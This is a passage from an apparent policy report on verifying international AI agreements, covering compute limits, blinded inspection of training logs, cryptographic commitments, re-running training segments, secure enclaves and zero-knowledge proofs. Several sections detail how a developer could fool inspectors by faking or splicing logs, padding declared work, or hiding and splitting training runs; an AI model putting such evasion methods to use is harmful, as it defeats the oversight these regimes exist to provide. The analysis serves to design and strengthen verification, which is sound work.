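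3. The inspector can confirm that the object is the one the agreement covers, and has another way to look for objects that the host has not presented. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an inspection system focused on declared nuclear sites had repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

4. Each side can examine the device and its software, and neither has sole control of them between that check and the test.

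5. The inspector can try the test on known objects, including some that should pass and some that should fail. The device receives no signal that would allow it to treat these trials differently from a real test.

6. Both sides have good reason to accept the reference data, either because they can check the data themselves or because of how they chose the reference object.

7. They know roughly how often the test gives a wrong answer, including when the host is trying to fool it, and have agreed on an acceptable error rate.

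8. Any data beyond the agreed answer stay with the host or are erased in a way that the host can verify.

9. The two sides have agreed how to settle a disputed result. This requires a preserved sample or an exact copy of the object, which neither side can alter unnoticed, and a rule for how much more the inspector may see.

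## What would AI verification software be asked to report?

Blinded software needs a target list, and no AI agreement in force in late 2026 supplies one. OPCW inspectors take their list from the schedules, which governments negotiated before anyone configured the instrument. Governments are still holding general talks about AI, and most of the detailed proposals come from researchers.

### What governments have agreed

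In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which give the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Neither commitment specifies anything for an inspector to look for in a developer's files.

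The November talks added little that anyone could check. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) did not report what these would contain or how they would apply.

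Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written rule would be poorly suited to software that reads training logs (the records of how a developer trained a model), because those logs can't show whether an officer later reviewed the model's advice.

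American companies have made more specific promises, though these are not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the one-page document commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. It does not specify what the auditors must test, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

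Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine similar models and report quite different things. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards may give auditors something definite to check, but they will describe how a company supervises its models rather than set limits on the models themselves.

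### What researchers have proposed

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside AI chips to programmes for whistleblowers. They consider only large-scale AI, which they define as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their examples of possible rules include the following:

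- Developers regularly test their most advanced models for risks to international security.
- They use agreed safeguards during training, deployment or both.
- They stop developing a model, or stop deploying it widely, while its risks are unmanageable.
- They publish the training compute or test results of their most advanced models.
- States restrict models built for military purposes, for example by limiting the use of weapons data in training.

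Much of the checking would be the same for all of these. Inspectors would need to determine which models, data and code a developer had actually used, then run the agreed tests on them.

Many proposals concentrate on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They use a limit on compute as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to make that goal easy to discuss.

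The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, has since turned a compute limit into the text of a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with rules that depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
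- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training that developers give to an existing model.

The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025. The team estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

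The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a rough but plausible figure, 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about 18 days to reach 10^22. The cap therefore helps enforce the outright ban much more than it helps enforce the monitoring rule.

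*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set a compute threshold, and their strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousandfold difference, as if drafts of a chemical treaty disagreed on whether a company could make a kilogram of a substance or a tonne.

The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a particularly dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose a low figure because they think a limit that is too high would do enormous harm. The toxicity of a Schedule 1 chemical such as sarin stays the same, but the right compute limit will change as better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2030 will probably be more capable than one from 2025.

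The draft treaty allows its members to revise the thresholds, but lowering them makes cheating easier. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At a lower threshold, a violator needs fewer chips and can hide them in a more ordinary building. Software that reads the logs of declared sites would not find that building.

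A limit on compute also gives developers a reason to look for more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes violations harder to detect or brings AI closer to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They suggest checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Verification software could hardly do this, since the most worrying discovery would be one that nobody had thought to put on its list of things to look for.

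### Which rules reduce to a fixed question?

A rule can go on a target list only if a program can check it the same way every time. The table gives one possible wording for each kind of rule, starting with those easiest to specify in advance.

| Rule | Question for the software | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Did this run use more than 10^24 FLOP? | Whether the limit matches the danger |
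| Declaration of large runs | Do the logs contain an undeclared run above 10^22 FLOP? | Whether the developer has other logs |
| Limit on deployment | Is the model in use identical to the approved one? | Whether anyone should have approved it |
| Required safety test | Did this model score below the agreed limit on this test? | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Ban on certain training data | Did the training data include any item on this list? | Paraphrases, translations and unlisted items |
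| Ban on a training method | Did the code use this method? | Variations on the method |
| Ban on dangerous capabilities | None, until the parties choose a test | Almost everything |

A compute total is the closest AI equivalent of a scheduled chemical. The software can report it without information about what the developer wanted the model for, just as AMDIS can report sarin without information about why it is in a tank.

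Even so, the parties would have to agree on what to count. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, save the model and call the next stage a new run. It could also use a large existing model to write training material for a new one, and count only the compute used to train the new one. Chips can do arithmetic at different precisions, so the agreement would need to state whether a quick, imprecise operation counts in full. These definitions would be awkward to negotiate, but once they exist a program can apply them without judgement.

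Measurement error is a different kind of problem. A harmless sample contains no sarin, whereas every training run uses some compute, and many developers would train right up to a limit. If the software's estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, a run measured at 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP might be above or below the limit. The parties could flag only runs clearly above the limit, but developers would soon treat the margin as extra allowance.

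Checking for banned training data is even more like a library search, and for exact copies it would work the same way. AMDIS can pick out a trace of sarin, but small amounts of banned data may be harder to detect. Baker and colleagues think the methods they cover could check a rule on 90 per cent of a model's training data but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because breaking the stricter rule might take only a small amount of compute. For example, a developer could leave a few hundred documents on nerve agents out of the main training run and add them in a short one afterwards.

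Limits on deployment divide in a similar way. Software can check whether a company is running the approved model by comparing two files exactly, but whether the model is causing harm depends on who uses it and for what. Baker and colleagues also doubt that an advanced model has to be in wide use to be dangerous, so a rule that applies only to mass deployment could miss a small group running one copy.

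"Dangerous capability" resembles the Convention's ban on any toxic chemical meant as a weapon. That ban depends on purpose, so nobody can turn it into a library of spectra. Similarly, a model that can explain how a virus spreads is useful to both a vaccine developer and someone planning an epidemic. Alignment, which the White House accord asks companies to monitor, is equally hard to define. It means roughly that a model does what its developers intend, and those intentions may be vague.

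Negotiators can avoid this problem by replacing the capability with a test and a maximum score. The software can then report whether a model stayed below that score, but choosing the test is hard. Baker and colleagues stress that even if inspectors can prove that a model stayed below an agreed score, someone still has to show that the score is related to the risk. Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is not yet advanced enough to measure many of the properties that matter.

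This makes compute an attractive target for much the same reason that scheduled chemicals are. Instruments can identify both, and both serve as proxies for dangers that instruments can't identify. Compute is the weaker proxy, because a Schedule 1 chemical at a commercial plant is almost always a bad sign, whereas a large training run might produce a model that can help build weapons or one that is very good at translation.

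### What developers want to keep secret

Baker and colleagues describe model weights, algorithms, and training and user data as highly sensitive. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A modern system has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. At one byte each, a trillion weights would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive.

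The theft of model weights would do more damage than the leak of a chemical recipe. A rival who learns the route to a pesticide still has to build a plant and make the process work, while a rival who copies the weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The rival can also train the model further or remove its safeguards.

The other secrets concern how the developer made the model. The architecture is the model's internal layout, such as the number of layers and how they connect. The data mix is the proportion of computer code, books, web pages and other material in the training data. The training recipe includes the order of the data, the settings that control how fast the model learns, and the post-training methods. A detailed training log could reveal most of this, much as a GC-MS file does for a chemical process. Conversations with users are also sensitive,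 because they contain other people's private information.

In his study of nuclear arms control, Baker expected chip owners to fear that inspections, or even a list of the chips' locations, would help spies and saboteurs. He noted that nearly all states had accepted a similar risk by disclosing where their nuclear energy facilities are.

In chemistry, what inspectors look for is usually separate from what the company wants to hide. An honest pesticide maker can have its sample confirmed free of nerve agent without revealing its catalyst. With AI, what the verification software is allowed to report often overlaps with what the developer wants to keep secret, because the rule applies to the product or to how the developer made it.

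Training compute shows how this works. Baker and colleagues point out that it is a function of the model's architecture and its training data. For a common type of language model, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Suppose the software reports an exact total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a rival has heard that the model has 100 billion weights. The rival can divide and find that the developer used about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is a useful fact, because the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data is one of the main choices in a training recipe.

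If the software reported only that the run was below 10^24 FLOP, the same rival would learn that the developer used at most 1.7 trillion tokens. This is much safer as long as developers stay well below the limit. But if most of them train as close to it as they can, the upper bound will be near the true figure. The compute total would then hardly be a secret, and developers would have more reason to protect the number of weights.

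The overlap is greater for other rules. A rival could learn from a test score how good the model is. A government may consider the strength of its best hacking model its most valuable secret, so it would probably accept only a pass or a fail. To enforce a ban on certain data, software must read the developer's data, and each match confirms that the developer used a particular source. If inspectors could keep changing the list of banned data, they could work out the data mix by the same process of elimination that would expose a company's catalyst.

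Bans on training methods create the worst overlap between what the software must check and what the developer wants to hide, because the method may be both. A rival could learn from a "no match" result that the developer does something else, which rules out one explanation for its success. A list of banned methods could also do harm, because negotiators would have to describe each dangerous technique precisely enough for software to recognise it, and anyone who read the description could try it. Governments had a similar worry about adding new nerve agents to the schedules.

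Some rules require developers to disclose the information being checked, so verifying it no longer conflicts with keeping it secret. If an agreement required developers to publish their training compute, the software would only have to confirm the published figure. Developers would know in advance what they had to reveal, and the blinding could cover the rest of the log. The arrangement at a Schedule 2 plant is similar, since inspectors there record the declared product's basic chemistry anyway.

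Scher and colleagues count the possibility that verification might leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. They think the risk is worth taking because they regard a race to superintelligence as a threat to human survival. A government that thinks the danger is smaller or further off would probably want much stronger protection before letting anyone's software near its weights.

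### The chemical treaty in AI research

Several papers on AI governance use the CWC as a precedent, but none appears to discuss blinded analysis. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws the closest parallel. It describes the OPCW's schedules, declarations, sampling and challenge inspections, and proposes a similar system for AI. Chips would report on their own activity, cloud companies would keep usage logs linked to customers' identities, and inspectors would audit large data centres. Countries could also request a challenge inspection if they suspected a site had exceeded a compute limit.

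That account describes sampling as inspectors testing materials for traces of chemical agents. It leaves out the software that can hide everything else in the sample. This omission is significant because a log of what each named customer does with its chips would need at least as much protection as the contents of a reactor.

Other papers deal with the OPCW more briefly. One case study in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) covers the OPCW's structure, its routine and challenge inspections, and what happens to states that do not comply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the OPCW's guide to industry inspections. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the Convention among treaties that provide for third-party checks.

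The principle behind blinding appears in AI research under other names, and comes mostly from cryptography and nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues, who based their framework on one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, call it confidentiality-preserving verification. The nuclear examples are useful, but many involve military secrets at government sites. Most AI developers are in a position closer to that of the private companies OPCW inspectors deal with, which fear losing trade secrets to competitors.

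One of Baker's nuclear examples is a form of blinding that needs no software. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning the warheads' design. The host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the contents, so the inspectors could count the shapes underneath.

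## Could software read training logs and report only breaches?

Software needs only a few numbers from a training log to check a limit on training compute. It can multiply them and report whether the result exceeds the limit, while the rest of the log stays hidden. Such a program would be far simpler than AMDIS. But the developer writes the log, so inspectors also need evidence that it describes the training run that took place.

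### What a log contains

A language model trains in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure the model's prediction error, called the loss, and adjust the weights slightly. The training program adds a line to the log every step or every few steps. It also regularly saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that the run can restart after a fault.

The table describes the log of an invented training run.

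| Entry | Invented value | Needed for a compute total? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model settings | 200 billion weights | Yes | The architecture |
| Batch size and number of steps | 5 million tokens, 1 million steps | Yes | How much data the developer used |
| Chips and running time | 10,000 chips, 1.5 million seconds | Yes | The size and rough cost of the run |
| Loss | A reading for every step | No | How quickly the method learns |
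| Learning rate | The size of each adjustment | No | Part of the training recipe |
| Data references | The source of every batch | No | The data mix |
| Faults and restarts | Engineers' notes | No | Which ideas failed |
| Checkpoints | Links to 1,500 saved copies | No | The whole model, if the links work |

Even the loss readings are sensitive, because a rival could compare them with its own to see whether the developer had found a better method. The checkpoints are by far the most valuable entry. Inspectors don't need them to calculate total compute, but may need them to check whether the log is true.

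GC-MS files all have the same basic structure, which AMDIS can rely on, but developers keep training logs in different ways, so an agreement would have to prescribe a standard format. Baker and colleagues point out that whoever writes a fixed program must foresee whatever developers might submit, and that strict formatting rules would make this easier. Human auditors, who can devise new tests as they go, and AI agents, whose memory could be wiped afterwards, would both be more flexible, but a human auditor could leak any intermediate result they see. A fixed program should be enough for a compute total.

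### A compute check with numbers

Suppose the agreed limit is 10^25 FLOP, which is within the range that researchers have proposed. The invented run has 200 billion weights and 5 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token in training. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

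The software can also estimate the total from the hardware. Each of the 10,000 chips can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 40 per cent of their capacity goes into useful arithmetic, a share known as utilisation, then over 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days, they perform

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (1.5 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The software compares the total with the limit and the two estimates with each other, allowing for an agreed margin of error. Its entire output is:

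- below 10^25
- consistent with declared hardware

These two yes-or-no answers can reveal at most two bits, however long the log is.

The hardware figure is useful only if inspectors can verify the number of chips and the running time for themselves. Otherwise the software is comparing two figures that the same developer wrote. If they can verify both, they can test whether the developer really trained on 10 trillion tokens, which would be a breach at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that run would have taken 3 million seconds, twice the declared time. Finishing it in 1.5 million seconds would have required 80 per cent utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training, so inspectors could be fairly confident that the larger run had not happened.

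A smaller secret run is easier to hide. At 50 per cent utilisation, the declared run would take 1.2 million seconds. A developer that claimed 40 per cent could report 1.5 million seconds and use all 10,000 chips for the remaining 300,000, about three and a half days. That is enough for a secret run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban outright.

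Inspectors could close this gap by assuming that every developer reaches 50 per cent and asking about any missing time. But an honest developer with inefficient software would then have to account for 300,000 seconds it had wasted. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such developers improve their software, possibly in exchange for payment. They accept that this would transfer technology, which may be unwelcome between rival states.

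### Where the rule of thumb fails

Some errors are fairly easy to correct. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. If 20 billion of the 200 billion weights were used for each token, the true total would be a tenth of the estimate. The rule also leaves out some of the work of processing very long texts. Chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they can perform more operations than the rule counts. An agreement would have to specify whether these repeats count towards the limit.

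Reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the work can go into writing answers that the developer never trains on. Suppose the 200-billion-weight model writes 1 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer keeps 250 billion for training. Writing takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the two stages require

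writing: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

training: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^11) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Software that applied the rule only to the training tokens would miss more than half the compute. The hardware check would also become less reliable. Models generate text one token at a time, which often leaves chips idle, so an honest developer's utilisation might be far below what inspectors expect.

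Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, can push a run over the limit without changing its log at all. Suppose a model with a trillion weights had written half of the 5 trillion tokens in the original example. Writing them would have taken

2 × 10^12 × (2.5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

If the agreement counts this work, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer has broken the limit. But the log of the new model's training would still show 6 × 10^24. The only sign of the larger model might be the name of a data file, and the larger model could belong to another company.

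The software would therefore need logs from every stage that counts, including stages where a model only writes text. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to count the operations in a declared job: applying a formula to the model and data, running parts of the code under a program that measures its work, or reading the counters built into the chips. The formula is the simplest, but someone has to update it whenever training methods change.

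### A record that the host wrote

The most important difference from chemical analysis is that a sample is material from the plant, while a training log is the developer's own account of what it did. Plant staff can fill a bottle from the wrong tank, but if they use the right one, they can't choose which traces the sample contains. A developer can change 10 trillion tokens to 5 trillion with a few keystrokes, possibly without leaving any sign in the file. If the developer leaves out a whole stage of training, the log contains no trace of that stage for better software to find.

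Retesting doesn't solve the problem either. A second laboratory can analyse a reserve portion of the sample and discover that the first result was wrong, whereas a second program that reads the same false log will get the same false total. Because digital copies are identical, a preserved copy can settle any argument about what the developer submitted, but it can't show whether the submission was true.

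### Tying the log to the run

A log is harder to fake if its contents are fixed during training. At regular intervals, the developer computes a cryptographic commitment to the latest entries and checkpoint, which is a short code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. The developer sends the code to the inspectors immediately and keeps the file. If it later produces the file, the inspectors can recompute the code and check whether the file has changed.

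Commitments prevent a developer from rewriting its log once it knows what the inspectors want to see. The developer could still write a false log from the start, although it would have to invent the entries as it went along. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also supply a value partway through training that changes the later results, which would show that the developer had not prepared them beforehand. They cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the chips securely record values during training. The declared run would later have to reproduce those values.

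#### Re-running random segments

The strongest way to link a log to a real run is to repeat some of the training. Inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the log is true, the resulting weights should nearly match those in the later checkpoint.

The results may not match exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and many AI chips don't add in a fixed order. Inspectors therefore have to allow for some difference. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments this random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

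In the invented run, the 1,500 checkpoints divide the training into segments of 1,000 seconds. If the developer faked 5 per cent of them and inspectors re-ran 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one fake would be

1 − 0.95^60 = 95 per cent

Sixty segments are 4 per cent of the run, and a separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips could repeat them in about a week. Each check would take less computing if the segments were shorter, but the checkpoints would need more storage. In a common set-up, a checkpoint that can restart training takes 12 bytes per weight, because the program saves two running averages along with each weight. That comes to 2.4 terabytes per checkpoint and 3,600 terabytes for the whole run.

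Random checks are much worse at finding a single false join. Suppose a developer deletes the middle of a run and presents the two ends as one continuous run, which brings the total below the limit. Every remaining segment is genuine except the one at the join, and 60 random checks have only a 4 per cent chance of including it. A quick test of every segment, such as a check for a sudden jump in the weights, is a better defence.

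#### Proving which data the model saw

A developer could also try to construct a false history that passes when inspectors re-run it. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two requirements. A declaration is faithful if the declared code and data produce the declared results. It is unique if carrying out the declared run is the only practical way to produce it.

Re-running segments tests whether a declaration is faithful. To test uniqueness, Baker and colleagues draw on a 2023 protocol by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud for proving which data a developer used. The model must start from verifiably random weights and train on the data in a verifiably random order. For example, the developer could commit to its data before the inspectors supply the random number that sets the order. These requirements prevent a cheating developer from choosing starting weights or a document order that would lead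 the model to a result prepared earlier.

The protocol also relies on the tendency of neural networks to memorise the data they have seen most recently. A checkpoint should therefore predict the latest batch unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data that it never used.

These tests have been tried in only a few experiments so far, and they rely on regularities that researchers have observed but not proven to always hold. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because when the model produces its own training data as it learns, nobody can put the data in random order beforehand.

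Developers could also cheat in the code. A "training" program might copy finished weights hidden in the data files, and it would give the same result every time inspectors ran it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to split their code into standard parts: one that makes predictions, one that calculates corrections and one that applies them. Inspectors could run each part separately and replace the part that calculates corrections with their own version. This would rule out simple copying, though a cleverer trick might still work.

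#### Measuring the hardware

Inspectors can also measure the training run itself, which is closer to what a GC-MS does at a chemical plant. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record some of the data passing between computers in a cluster. If the traffic didn't match the declared run, inspectors would know something was wrong.

The volume of data makes this difficult. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal more, but those links are about ten times faster and use proprietary technology that is very hard to modify. Nobody has yet found a way to confirm from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program.

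Power meters are simpler but less precise. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the amount of data it moves. Time of day can also matter. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. The same reading could come from a certain amount of training or a different amount of text generation, so meters are better at showing that a cluster was busy than at showing what it was doing.

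Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor next to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the declared job. In November 2024 they estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. It would need a tamper-resistant enclosure, and both sides would have to trust a device with access to the most valuable data in the building.

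### Three ways to keep the rest secret

Software that only adds up the entries in a training log needs very little computing power. Re-running segments of the training needs thousands of times more, along with access to the weights, data and code. The inspectors and the developer therefore have to agree where these checks run and what information can leave.

The two parties could use an isolated computer that both have checked, a secure enclave inside a chip, or a zero-knowledge proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives recent timings for such proofs.

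| | What both sides must trust | Cost and scale | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer | The chips, the shielding of the room and the people guarding it | No measured cost; about a week on 1,000 chips in the invented example | The agreed answer and anything that escapes from the room |
| Secure enclave | The chip's design, manufacture and secret keys | Used in a pilot of safety tests; cost for a large training run unclear | The agreed answer and anything that a hardware flaw exposes |
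| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the proof software and the link between the committed files and the real model | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, without checking the training | The architecture and an exact test score, in the system by Liang and colleagues |

#### An isolated computer

In Baker and colleagues' arrangement, the inspectors supply and operate the computer, so they know it runs their tests properly. The developer controls the room around it, and the developer's guards block outside cables and radio signals, watch the operators' screens and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. The computer can process a large amount of data while releasing only the agreed answer.

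This resembles a chemical plant inspection, where the OPCW brings the GC-MS and the host checks the drives before the team goes home. The stakes are much higher, though, because the computer would hold complete copies of the model, and a bribed guard could do enormous damage. Baker and colleagues reply that developers already accept this kind of risk in their own data centres.

Inspectors also have to worry about hidden functions in the chips. To repeat the training closely, they would like to use the same type of chip as the developer, but a hostile government might have had such a function built into it. They could instead ask the developer to convert its code for a chip they trust. Simulating the developer's chip in software would be safer still, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. It would be practical only for tiny samples.

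Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things still to be built. But little of it would be needed, since one small cluster could check the logs of many large ones.

#### A secure enclave

A secure enclave replaces the guarded room with protections inside the chip. Both sides first examine the program. The developer then supplies its encrypted log, and the chip decrypts it only for that program. The chip signs the result so the inspectors can tell which program produced it. The inspectors can also keep their test data secret, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test.

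Several chip companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced versions of this technology, which the industry calls Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues' questions for experts included how much the technology would slow an entire large training run, but even a large slowdown would hardly matter for a program that only reads a log.

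Security is a bigger concern. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security hardware. Updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A government that broke into the enclave could read everything the developer had put into it.

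The cost depends on which chips need the protection. A few secure chips are enough if the enclave only has to read the log, but every training chip needs the protection if the chips have to certify what they did. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000. At that price, replacing the 10,000 chips in the invented run would cost $300 million. Baker and colleagues put the cost for 4 million chips at $120 billion.

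#### A zero-knowledge proof

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the numbers in a committed log give a total below 10^25 without revealing any of them. The proof should need little computation because the arithmetic is simple. It would guarantee that the developer had calculated the total correctly from the log, but the log could still be false.

Proving the whole training run would solve that problem for the declared run, but it would take far too long. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system called Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image model much smaller than today's language models. At that speed, proving the invented run's million steps one after another would take more than 28 years, even if each step were as small as one of VGG-11's.

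Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so it can't adapt the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the model predicts the text, and the auditor can check the proof in less than half a second.

This is fast enough to be useful, but it can't verify a compute limit, because the score doesn't show how much compute went into the model. The timings cover only the main operations in the model, for passages of 512 tokens. The invented model is about 15 times the size of the largest model timed. The proof also runs on a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so inspectors would need to know that this copy behaves like the model the developer uses.

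The proof doesn't hide everything about the model. Both sides need to know the architecture to set it up, so a developer with a secret design would have to disclose it. The auditor also receives the exact score, although a proof that the score was within the agreed range would reveal less. Finally, the auditor chooses the text, and Liang and colleagues note that an unusually good score on a passage can indicate that the model memorised it in training. An auditor who could keep choosing passages might therefore learn what was in the developer's data.

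For now, the isolated computer looks like the most practical way to re-run training, because proofs are too slow and governments have good reasons to distrust enclaves. Any of the three would work for adding up a log.

### Runs that nobody declared

Even if the log is accurate and the software reads it correctly, the verdict covers only one run. The developer may have trained another model later on the same chips, or on chips the inspectors don't know about. OPCW inspectors face the same limit, since a clean sample from one plant doesn't show what is happening at another.

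Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all the time on chips that inspectors know about. The invented run lasted 1.5 million seconds, less than 5 per cent of a year. To rule out a second large run on those chips, the developer would have to explain what they did for most of the rest of the year. The inspectors would need records of all the chips' other work, including answering users and running non-AI programs such as weather simulations.

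Checking records of what a model wrote for its users involves far more sensitive material, because these records can contain medical details or government secrets. Storing them costs roughly 0.01 per cent as much as running the model, but creates a privacy risk. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only a random sample, deleting it after a few days, or letting large customers store their own records.

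A cheating developer would also have a reason to exaggerate its honest work. It could declare the same job twice, or submit code padded with calculations it never ran, and use the spare time for a secret model. The software would have to look for duplicates and padding as well as totals that are too high. Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to detect than duplicates.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way for inspectors to need fewer logs. They would put chips in groups of a fixed size, such as 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors could then check the cables instead of reading records of everything the chips had done. The method wouldn't stop a group from training a small model on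 its own.

Log-reading software can't help find chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes other ways to find them, including infrared satellite images, electricity use, customs records and large payments to chip makers. A government might be able to evade each of these methods. It could put a data centre underground, release its heat into a lake or build it inside a power plant, and it could buy the chips through shell companies.

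Splitting training across several sites makes the search harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips at different sites could jointly carry out a large run, and each group might look too small to matter. They therefore think inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few places to start. Chips sold before tracking began would still be a problem.

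Such a gap can be serious. Baker describes how Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite international inspections of its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system, and he found no known major failure since, but international inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to learn where to look.

Inspectors of AI training would also depend on the people who work on it. A secret training run needs engineers, managers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest regular private interviews with staff, at a place the inspectors control, so that an employer can't tell who has spoken up. Inspectors may learn less this way as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would need to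 know about a secret run.

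## Could software examine model weights without exposing them?

A training log can show how much compute went into a model, but little about what the finished model can do. Inspectors need the weights, or at least a way to run them, to learn what it can do. Developers guard their weights more closely than almost anything else, so inspection software would have to examine all of the weights and release only a short answer.

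How well this works depends on what the software is checking for. Software can check in a few minutes whether two files are identical, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights alone whether a model has a dangerous skill. The table lists five possible findings, starting with the easiest to establish.

| Finding | Method | What leaves the secure environment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the declared model | Compare hashes | Match or no match | The developer may be using another file |
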